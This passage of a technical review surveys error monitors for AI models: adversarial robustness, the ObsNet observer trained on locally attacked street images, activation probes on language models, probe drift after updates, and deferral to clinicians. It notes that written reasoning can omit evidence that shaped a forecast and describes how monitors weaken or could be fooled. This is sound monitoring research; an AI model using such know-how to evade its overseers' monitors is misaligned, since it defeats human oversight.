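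Each case in the toy problem has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each a random number with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy alone will rely mostly on the weak features.

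Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, making them look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that relies on the weak features is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature still works, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

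No classifier can have both 99.9% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy here. Without an attack, the strong feature points to one class and the weak features come from the other in 5% of cases, and the weak features are right in all of these conflicts. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors in at most 1% of all cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. The attack turns 95% of cases into conflicts in which the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows it in at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most about 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

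The exact bound also covers cases in which the features agree. Let p be the chance that the strong feature is right, u the classifier's error rate on unattacked cases where the features agree, and v its error rate on unattacked conflicts. Then

clean error = pu + (1 − p)v

accuracy under attack = pv + (1 − p)u ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × clean error

The inequality holds whenever p is at least 1/2. For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

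Street images may contain weak features too, such as faint textures that help tell road from pavement. If robust training stops a network from using them, accuracy will fall. The toy problem proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict in this way, but it doesn't show that they do for photographs.

### Whether image classes are far enough apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on standard image datasets. They looked for the closest pairs of images from different classes, measuring distance as the largest difference at any pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

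| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broad categories. For it and SVHN, the figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.)

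In every dataset, the closest images of different classes are more than twice the attack size apart. Yang and colleagues prove that if this holds for all possible images, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. This classifier assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. An attack of 0.031 can change each distance by at most 0.031, so the altered image is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from every other class, and the classifier still labels it correctly.

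By the same reasoning, the toy problem is unusual because its classes overlap and the attack covers the whole distance between their means. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack covers only about a seventh of the smallest distance between classes that Yang and colleagues found.

However, distances within a sample can be misleading, as the toy problem shows. In a sample of 50,000 cases with 10,000 weak features each, chance variation would almost certainly put every pair from different classes more than 4 apart in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem can have more than 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about all possible images assumes that the datasets represent those images well.

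The classifier in the proof also requires information about every possible image of each class, whereas a real network learns from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one from data. It argues that robust classification needs more data, so an algorithm may not be able to learn a robust classifier from the same data.

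Experiments by Yang and colleagues support the view that learning is the difficulty. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. The network had learned to resist attacks on its training images, but this resistance carried over poorly to new ones.

Adding dropout during training reduced this gap. On SVHN, combining dropout with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output when the image changes slightly, raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. A better training method can therefore improve both, although clean accuracy was still below the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout.

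### Robust accuracy by 2026

Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together over the years. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a well-known network from 2018 had 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy. The leader in late 2020, helped by extra training data, had 91.1% and 65.9%.

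*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks in the ranking with ordinary ones. The results for the most robust network in each of three tests follow.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

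Part of the difference in clean accuracy comes from the networks' designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most dependable because every robust network there was compared with an ordinary one of exactly the same architecture, but many of the ordinary networks were trained with an older recipe, so the true gap could be larger. One robust ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

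The newest network in the ranking dated from 2024, so these were still the ranking's best results when Bunzel examined it in July 2026. They may be slightly too high. The same method, MeanSparse, produced all three leading networks, and according to RobustBench, a different attack lowers the method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.8% to 42.3%.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that robustness must reduce accuracy on real images, but available methods still reduce it considerably. Even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on about a quarter of attacked images, and its robust accuracy doesn't show which ones. Unknown objects are a further problem, because a segmentation network without a class for cows will mislabel a cow however robust it is.

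### How ObsNet learns from provoked errors

ObsNet leaves the segmentation network unchanged and estimates the chance that each pixel's predicted label is wrong. It has almost the same architecture as the segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights. Its inputs are the image, the segmentation network's output and the activations of several of that network's intermediate layers. ConfidNet takes only the activations near the end of the network.

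For one pixel, let w be 1 if the segmentation network's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let o be ObsNet's output. ObsNet minimises the log loss

−w log o − (1 − w) log(1 − o)

Besnier and colleagues made errors count two or three times as much as correct labels, because errors were rarer. This changes the meaning of the output. If a pixel has a chance q of being wrong and errors count k times, the average loss is lowest at

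o = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.2 and k = 3, the best output o is 0.43, so an engineer shouldn't read o directly as the chance of an error. Ranking the pixels by o still gives the same order as ranking them by q, because o always rises with q.

An accurate network provides few errors to learn from, which also limited ConfidNet. Besnier and colleagues produced more with what they call local adversarial attacks. They select a region of random shape in a training image and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the segmentation network's loss. They then move every pixel in the region by a fixed step ε in the direction that raises the loss:

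altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss) × mask

The mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The segmentation network now mislabels much of the region, but the true labels are still available because the picture shows the same street. ObsNet learns to find the mislabelled pixels. A variant of the attack moves the pixels towards a randomly chosen wrong class instead.

The altered regions are meant to stand in for unknown objects, such as animals or helicopters, although they don't look like them. The method assumes that altered regions and unknown objects disturb the segmentation network's internal activations in similar ways. Only training requires the altered images, so ObsNet examines ordinary camera images when in use.

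### Detection on three datasets

Besnier and colleagues compared ObsNet with ten other methods. The table shows the false-positive rates of six methods, where lower is better. The ensemble consists of three separately trained segmentation networks, and the dropout method averages 50 passes through one network.

| Method | CamVid | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.4% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
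| Temperature scaling | 63.8% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| ConfidNet | 60.9% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| Ensemble | 56.2% | 51.7% | 60.3% |
| Dropout | 49.3% | 45.7% | 61.1% |
| ObsNet | 44.6% | 44.7% | 60.3% |

The paper describes this as the rate of false alarms when a method detects 95% of the errors. Its other figures better fit the opposite definition, the share of wrong pixels accepted when 95% of the right ones are. ObsNet's area under the precision-recall curve on CamVid was 97.6%, which would be implausibly high for detecting errors, since they make up only 18% of the pixels.

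Under the second definition, the CamVid figures imply that the segmentation network labels 818 of 1,000 typical pixels correctly and 182 wrongly, and that ObsNet would flag 101 of the wrong pixels and 41 of the correct ones. Of the pixels ObsNet accepted, 9.5% would be wrong, compared with 13.3% for softmax confidence and 10.4% for dropout. The retrained segmentation network would label 261 of the 1,000 pixels wrongly, without any attack and before any pixels were flagged.

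ObsNet was clearly better than softmax confidence on CamVid and StreetHazards. It beat dropout by 4.7 points on CamVid but by only about one point on StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly, where its main advantage over dropout is speed. On BDD Anomaly it tied with the ensemble and beat softmax confidence by only 3.2 points, possibly because motorcycles and trains look more like familiar vehicles than a pasted animal does, though the experiments did not test this.

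These measures count an ordinary mislabelled pixel and a pixel of an unknown object the same way, so they don't show how many of the animals ObsNet found. According to the supplement to *Triggering Failures*, ObsNet also had the lowest false-positive rate on the original CamVid test images, which have no animals. Its rate was 47.7%, compared with 61.9% for softmax confidence and 52.2% for ConfidNet.

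ObsNet was less successful at calibration. Its calibration error on CamVid was 0.446, compared with 0.356 for temperature scaling, using a variant of ECE that adapts its bins to the data. Temperature scaling was also better calibrated on the other two datasets.

### Which parts of the method matter

Training ObsNet without the altered images raised its false-positive rate from 44.6% to 54.2% on CamVid, from 44.7% to 50.1% on StreetHazards and from 60.3% to 62.4% on BDD Anomaly. It then did worse than dropout on every dataset and worse than ConfidNet on BDD Anomaly, so its lead came from the errors those images provoked. However, training with the images also raised the calibration error on CamVid from 0.396 to 0.446.

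The alterations worked best when they covered a connected region. In the variant that moves pixels towards another class, the false-positive rate on CamVid was 51.9% when the attack altered the whole image, 54.2% for scattered pixels, 45.5% for a square and 44.6% for a random shape. Besnier and colleagues call random shapes essential, but the difference from squares is small and they don't report how much results vary between training runs.

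They also tested changes to the architecture on CamVid, without the altered images.

| Version of ObsNet | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 54.2% | 0.891 |
| Without a copy of the segmentation network's weights at the start | 55.7% | 0.887 |
| Without the image as input | 57.0% | 0.882 |
| Much smaller network | 60.3% | 0.853 |
| Without intermediate activations | 81.3% | 0.744 |

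Removing the intermediate activations hurt ObsNet by far the most, leaving it worse than softmax confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.832. This is good evidence that the inner layers of a segmentation network contain information about its errors that an observer can use. Removing the image mattered much less, presumably because the activations already encode it.

The CamVid results may be somewhat optimistic, because Besnier and colleagues seem to have chosen the best combination of step size and attack type on the same images with animals that they used for the final comparison.

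### A newer network and a later comparison

These experiments used a version of SegNet, a segmentation network that was already dated in 2021. The supplement to *Triggering Failures* repeats the BDD Anomaly test with DeepLab v3+, a more recent network. ObsNet then had a false-positive rate of 58.8%, compared with 60.0% for dropout, 60.3% for softmax confidence and 64.5% for ConfidNet. According to the supplement, ConfidNet did poorly because a more accurate network makes fewer errors. ObsNet avoided this problem, but its lead over softmax confidence shrank from 3.2 points with SegNet to 1.5.

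The supplement also tests whether ObsNet can detect attacks on square patches of CamVid images. ObsNet's false-positive rate was 42.1%, compared with 67.5% for softmax confidence. The test favours ObsNet, which was trained on attacks of nearly the same type. An attacker who knew about the observer might try to deceive both networks at once, which would be a harder test.

On their project page, Besnier and colleagues report a later comparison on unusual objects on roads. ObsNet's false-positive rate was 26.7%, compared with 72.1% for softmax confidence and 69.5% for dropout. Among the methods trained without examples of unknown objects, only one had a lower rate (25.9%), but its area under the precision-recall curve was 52.3%, against 75.4% for ObsNet.

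Two methods that did train on pictures of unknown objects had far lower false-positive rates, 9.8% and 15.0%, and larger areas under the curve. Two others that trained on such pictures had rates above 60%, so this training does not guarantee a good detector. Still, someone who can collect suitable pictures may do better with them than with altered street scenes.

### The cost of running the observer

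Because ObsNet is about as large as the segmentation network, adding it roughly doubles the computation and memory needed for each image. If the segmentation network takes 20 milliseconds per image, the two take about 40 run one after the other, and the system processes 25 images a second instead of 50. Besnier and colleagues concede that this is not ideal for real-time use. Softmax confidence needs almost no extra computation, so ObsNet is worth using on data like BDD Anomaly only if a small improvement in detection justifies doubling the computation.

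The alternatives that came closest to ObsNet's results needed more computation. On the same graphics processor, ObsNet was 21 times as fast as dropout with 50 passes. The ensemble of three networks has a smaller disadvantage than dropout, since it needs only three passes, but it takes three times the memory of one network. A much smaller observer would save computation, but it had a clearly higher false-positive rate in the architecture test.

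Training ObsNet also requires labelled images and access to the segmentation network's gradients, which the attacks use. In operation, ObsNet still needs the network's intermediate activations, so it can't monitor a network whose supplier doesn't provide access to them.

ObsNet marks probable errors without correcting them, so the segmentation network's labels don't change, and neither does its mean overlap of 49.6% on CamVid. If the network labels a cow as road, ObsNet can raise an alarm, but another part of the system has to decide whether to brake, consult a different sensor such as lidar, or hand control to a person. That decision is difficult because ObsNet also flags the edges of familiar objects and things that are small or far away. A high score means that the label is probably wrong, but it doesn't distinguish a cow in the road from the blurred outline of a parked car.

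## Probes that read a frozen language model

ObsNet is about as large as the network it monitors, but an observer for a language model can be much smaller. A single linear formula applied to the model's activations is often enough. Researchers call such a small observer a probe.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations, and computes a new list at every layer. Engineers train a probe for correctness as they train an observer for a classifier, using the frozen model's activations at one layer and a label, right or wrong, for each answer. A linear probe estimates the chance that an answer is right as

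p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight. Training sets the weights w and the constant b by minimising log loss. Mistral 7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe for it has only 4,097 adjustable numbers.

The engineer can use the activations of one token, such as the last, or combine those of all tokens. A plain average dilutes evidence found in only a few tokens, because its score w · h is the average of the tokens' scores. One revealing token among 1,000 gets only a thousandth of the weight. An attention probe instead uses a weighted average. It learns to score each token's relevance, and a softmax turns these scores into weights, so a few tokens can get most of the weight.

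A probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's activations. A weak probe needs few labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 from a direction fitted on 50 question-answer triples. Most of the studies below used thousands of labelled answers.

### Probes on forecasting questions

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues built probes for models that forecast news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer trained with a method similar to RLVR. For each question, the model usually reads a few news articles, reasons, and gives a short answer with a probability that it is right. A second language model judged whether each answer matched what happened.

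Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on about 52,000 questions with one answer each, holding out a tenth of the questions for validation. The test set had 302 other questions, each answered ten times. They tried all 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and seven points in the reasoning. Layers 19 to 24 best separated right answers from wrong ones. The team chose a probe that reads layer 21 at the end of the reasoning and measures how activations vary together across tokens.

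They repeated the experiment on two general models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. They trained each probe on 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions, used another 1,930 answers to choose the layer and type of probe, and tested the chosen probe on 2,960 answers. The chosen probe averaged the activations of layer 28 in GLM-4.7-Flash and used attention at layer 18 in GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
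|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the forecasting model, the probe halved ECE but ranked answers no better than stated confidence did. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled answers, which were not used to adjust the stated confidence. Since the two ranked answers equally well, post-hoc calibration of the stated confidence might have reduced ECE as much without using activations. The team also seems to have chosen this probe by its results on the test questions, so those results may slightly overstate its performance.

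On the GLM models, the probe did better on both measures, but it could read the model's reasoning, which sometimes contained a draft answer or a stated probability. With those cases removed, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 on the remaining 1,747 answers for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 on the remaining 423 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111). The lead on GLM-4.7-Flash is not distinguishable from zero, although a test on a seventh of the answers could easily miss a real gain. The improvement in calibration on that model is much clearer.

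A probe on the forecasting model that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. It gives the same score to all ten answers to a question, so it can only tell easy questions from hard ones. The model was right at least 86% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer and at most 33% of the time otherwise, so the probe may depend heavily on whether the articles seem to contain an answer.

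Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 78.5% of the 107, a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability. They call the probe a lie detector, but some agreement is expected because the same activations go on to produce the stated probability. The 107 cases do show that the written reasoning can leave out evidence that affected the forecast.

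A further test, on mathematics, used a fairer baseline by applying post-hoc calibration to the model's stated confidence. The team trained Qwen3-8B with the DCPO recipe, fitted a probe on 3,999 problems and tested it on 580 answers to competition problems. The probe was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for token probabilities, the best alternative. But the recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE, 0.125 compared with 0.143 for the probe, so calibration on this model did not require the activations.

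### Information that output confidence lacks

A probe that predicts errors well adds nothing if it only recovers the confidence that the model already outputs. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, April 2026) measured how much information the middle layers add beyond that confidence. The probes predicted the log loss of single tokens in Wikipedia text, so an "error" here is a token to which the model gave too low a probability, not necessarily a false statement.

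The control for confidence has two steps. Carmichael first fitted a formula that predicts a token's loss from the model's top probability and the overall size of its activations, and trained the probe to predict whether the actual loss was higher than that. The study then reports a partial correlation, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss after removing what the two control variables explain. With a single control variable z, the partial correlation of x and y is

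[r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

where each r is an ordinary correlation, here between ranks. Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, which looks useful, and both have a correlation of −0.7 with confidence. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.02, so the probe adds almost nothing.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the control lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer and removed what that network could explain. The table shows the correlation that remained after each control. Carmichael treats partial correlations of 0.15 or less as no usable signal.

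| Family | Models | After controlling for confidence | After also controlling for the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 sizes | 0.29 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6 sizes | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Phi-3 | Mini | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B and 4B | 0.22 and 0.19 | 0.16 and 0.06 |
| Llama | 3.2 1B | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Llama | 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.03 and 0.00 |

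As with image classifiers, an observer can improve the ranking only where such extra information exists, and a larger observer or more labels would not make up for its absence. A probe could still correct the model's calibration, but so could a post-hoc method that doesn't need activations.

The claim that architecture decides whether the information exists is based on Pythia, a set of models trained on nearly the same data with the same recipe. Three Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) ended at about 0.10, while six other configurations ended between 0.21 and 0.38. But Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differ greatly despite having the same numbers of layers, heads and activations, so training matters too.

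The values also changed a lot during training. Pythia 1.4B, one of the models without a usable signal at the end, had a value of 0.214 nearly halfway through. Pythia 1B fell to 0.134 and then recovered to 0.246. Part of the difference between configurations may therefore depend on when training stopped.

Adding a stricter control, the entropy of the output probabilities, lowered the figure for Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.240 to 0.103. In practice, the probes added little to output confidence in catching errors. When each method flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, 14.9% of all errors were caught by the probe but missed by output confidence, compared with 13.0% if the probe was replaced by random flagging. The probes also performed close to chance on fluent falsehoods that the model stated with high confidence, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

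### Invented details in long answers

Probes look more useful when they are trained directly on factual errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers that mix true and false details. The probe scores each token as the model generates it. Each detail gets the highest score among its tokens, since often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

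Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the details by searching the web. Its labels agreed with a person's in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test, it found 81% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details, so both the training labels and the test results contain noise.

The table gives the AUROC for separating invented details or wrong answers from sound ones. "Best output measure" is the best of three scores based on token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers.

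| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B, best output measure | Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | Llama 3.3 70B, best output measure | Llama 3.3 70B, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

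The probes' lead was large on long answers. On short answers and mathematics, the smaller model's output measures did slightly better than its probe.

Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the models in which Carmichael found no usable signal beyond confidence, though Carmichael tested the pretrained version and Obeso and colleagues tested a version trained to follow instructions. Even so, a poor result for token loss evidently does not rule out a useful probe for invented facts. In a long answer, a token's probability depends on both whether the fact is right and how many ways the sentence could continue, so a probe can add more information beyond confidence.

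These probes are still not accurate enough for routine use. At a threshold that flags 10% of the sound details, the linear probe on the 70B model found 65% of the invented ones. If one detail in ten is invented, then among 1,000 details it would flag 65 of the 100 invented ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so most of its alarms would be false. Obeso and colleagues also used a stronger version of the probe to block answers to short factual questions when its score rose too high. Meaningfully reducing errors this way also blocked about half of the correct answers.

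The stronger version adds LoRA, a set of small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers. This raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.867 to 0.905 for the 70B model. However, the main network is no longer frozen, so the text it writes can change. Obeso and colleagues limited this change with a training penalty.

Other papers keep the model frozen and change the probe. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better detection with nonlinear probes. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where a name or date begins and ends and another to judge whether it is invented. These methods don't help much with false relations between real things, such as crediting a real scientist with someone else's discovery, because no single detail is invented.

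### New topics and updated models

How well a probe transfers depends on its training data. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. The forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from another news source, but the probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence, which had ECEs of 0.089 and 0.178.

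Probes that read only the question transfer between some topics. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on trivia, and the probes predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the model's stated confidence did. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), mathematical reasoning makes such prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found a similar limit when a model reasoned at length after the probe took its reading. On GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small nonlinear probe had 0.76, so some of the information was present but no longer in a form that a linear probe could use.

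Updates to the model can also make a probe outdated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes to flag harmful requests, personal data and similar content in two models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by a median of 0.006 or less. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it by a median of 0.037, and by at least 0.05 in 43% of the comparisons.

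New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the information rather than erased it. In a smaller test, Duan realigned the activations without new labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

Probes for correctness may be harder to repair, because an update can change which questions a model answers correctly, whereas the harmful requests in Duan's tests stayed harmful after the update. An engineer would have to label some of the new answers to check whether the probe's estimates still hold. Even a probe that still ranks cases well may need a new threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for safety shifted the behaviour of fixed thresholds more than the same amount of general fine-tuning, and cites advice to retrain probes after fine-tuning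 and recalibrate them after updates.

### Closed models

Users of closed models such as Claude and GPT see only text, so they can't fit probes to the activations, but access to activations may help less than expected. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens of an open model's reasoning to try to predict whether its answer would be correct. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, and a separate language model given only the text had 0.770. With only 45 wrong answers among 412, the test could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

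In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one observer for several closed models. Like the separate confidence model in the RLCR study, the observer is a fine-tuned language model. It has 8 billion parameters and can process images. It reads a question, any accompanying images and a closed model's answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The training answers came from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks, 11 of which use images. The results below are for 1,953 other answers, 1,376 of them to text-only questions.

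| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence with post-hoc calibration | 0.610 | 0.034 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |

After post-hoc calibration, stated confidence was better calibrated than Pinocchio but remained poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Pinocchio ranked them better, partly because its input named the benchmark and the model that wrote the answer. Without those names, its AUROC was 0.813. This lower figure is the better guide to performance on users' own questions, which don't come from a benchmark. On 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others did not, Pinocchio ranked the correct answers higher, so it was not simply recognising hard questions.

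The probe also worked on models it had not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.814 across thirteen of them. This required including answers from weaker models in the training set. With only four strong models in training, the average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Calibration transferred less well. ECE was 0.21 to 0.30 on four unseen models, but using about 100 labelled answers from each reduced it to 0.05 to 0.06.

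Researchers can also run a closed model's text through an open model and apply a probe to the open model. When Obeso and colleagues used their LoRA probes on text from other models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model did not encode the facts needed to detect an error. This would make the method less reliable for the strongest closed models.

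Users who don't want to train anything can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If four of five answers agree, the entropy is 0.50. If all five agree, it is 0, even when they are all wrong, so semantic entropy can't detect consistent mistakes.

Hayes and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy and similar methods take five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. They tested these methods on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they performed near chance on hard questions, even with more samples, though they worked on easy questions with short answers. For the closed models, they instead compared answers sampled from a small open model, which is weak evidence of how consistent the closed models' own answers would have been.

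## Deciding when a screening model should defer to a clinician

Hospitals often can't inspect or change a diagnostic model, because regulators may require the manufacturer to lock the model's weights and the manufacturer may keep its design secret. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is an observer that works without this access. It reads only the model's output score and either accepts the model's answer or defers the case to a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested it on mammograms and chest X-rays in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

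In ordinary selective prediction, a model abstains based only on how likely it is to be wrong. CoDoC's decision to defer also depends on how likely the clinician is to be wrong on the same kind of case.

### Learning where the clinician does better

CoDoC learns from the model's score, the clinician's opinion, and the confirmed outcome (for instance, from a biopsy) for each past case. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that CoDoC needs no images and that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

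The score runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), so a score near 0 is also a confident answer. The score need not be calibrated, because CoDoC learns from the outcomes how often the model is right at each score.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past scans and sorts them into three score ranges.

| Model's score | Scans | Model's errors | Clinician's errors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
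| Below 0.2 | 700 | 7 (1%) | 21 (3%) | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 24 (12%) | Clinician |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 8 (8%) | 15 (15%) | Model |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | 60 | |

If the hospital defers only the middle range, it makes 7 + 24 + 8 = 39 errors. That is 26 fewer than the model makes alone and 21 fewer than the clinician makes alone, and the clinician reads only 200 scans.

This count treats all errors alike, but a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. The model calls every scan in the lowest range healthy, so its 7 errors there are all missed cases. Suppose the clinician's 21 errors in that range are 3 missed cases and 18 false alarms. Deferring these scans to the clinician would catch 4 more cases and add 18 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed case does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. The clinician would then have to read 900 scans.

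CoDoC handles this choice with a weight λ between 0 and 1. It maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity, where sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Deferral changes the result only if the clinician disagrees with the model, so the advantage of deferring at score z is

model says healthy: A(z) = λ P(z, clinician flags | disease) − (1 − λ) P(z, clinician flags | healthy)

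model says disease: A(z) = (1 − λ) P(z, clinician clears | healthy) − λ P(z, clinician clears | disease)

CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive. When a disease is rare, weighting sensitivity and specificity equally makes a missed case count more than a false alarm, because sensitivity is calculated over a much smaller group. If 2% of people have the disease, λ = 0.5 makes one missed case count as much as 49 false alarms.

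Leibig and colleagues had already tried a simpler method, which searches for the score thresholds that work best on past cases. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4% for radiologists and AI combined, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for an average radiologist alone. When past cases include few cancers, many thresholds give exactly the same result, so the search provides no basis for choosing among them. CoDoC instead spreads each past case over neighbouring scores, which produces smooth curves and a single set of boundaries. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost identically with plenty of past cases and that smoothing helped when there were few past cases.

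### Mammograms in Britain and the United States

In the British screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The test set came from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on other cases in the same dataset and tuned it either for fewer false positives or for fewer missed cancers. The counts in the table follow from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

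| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False positives | Human reads per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 145 | 1,550 | 0 |
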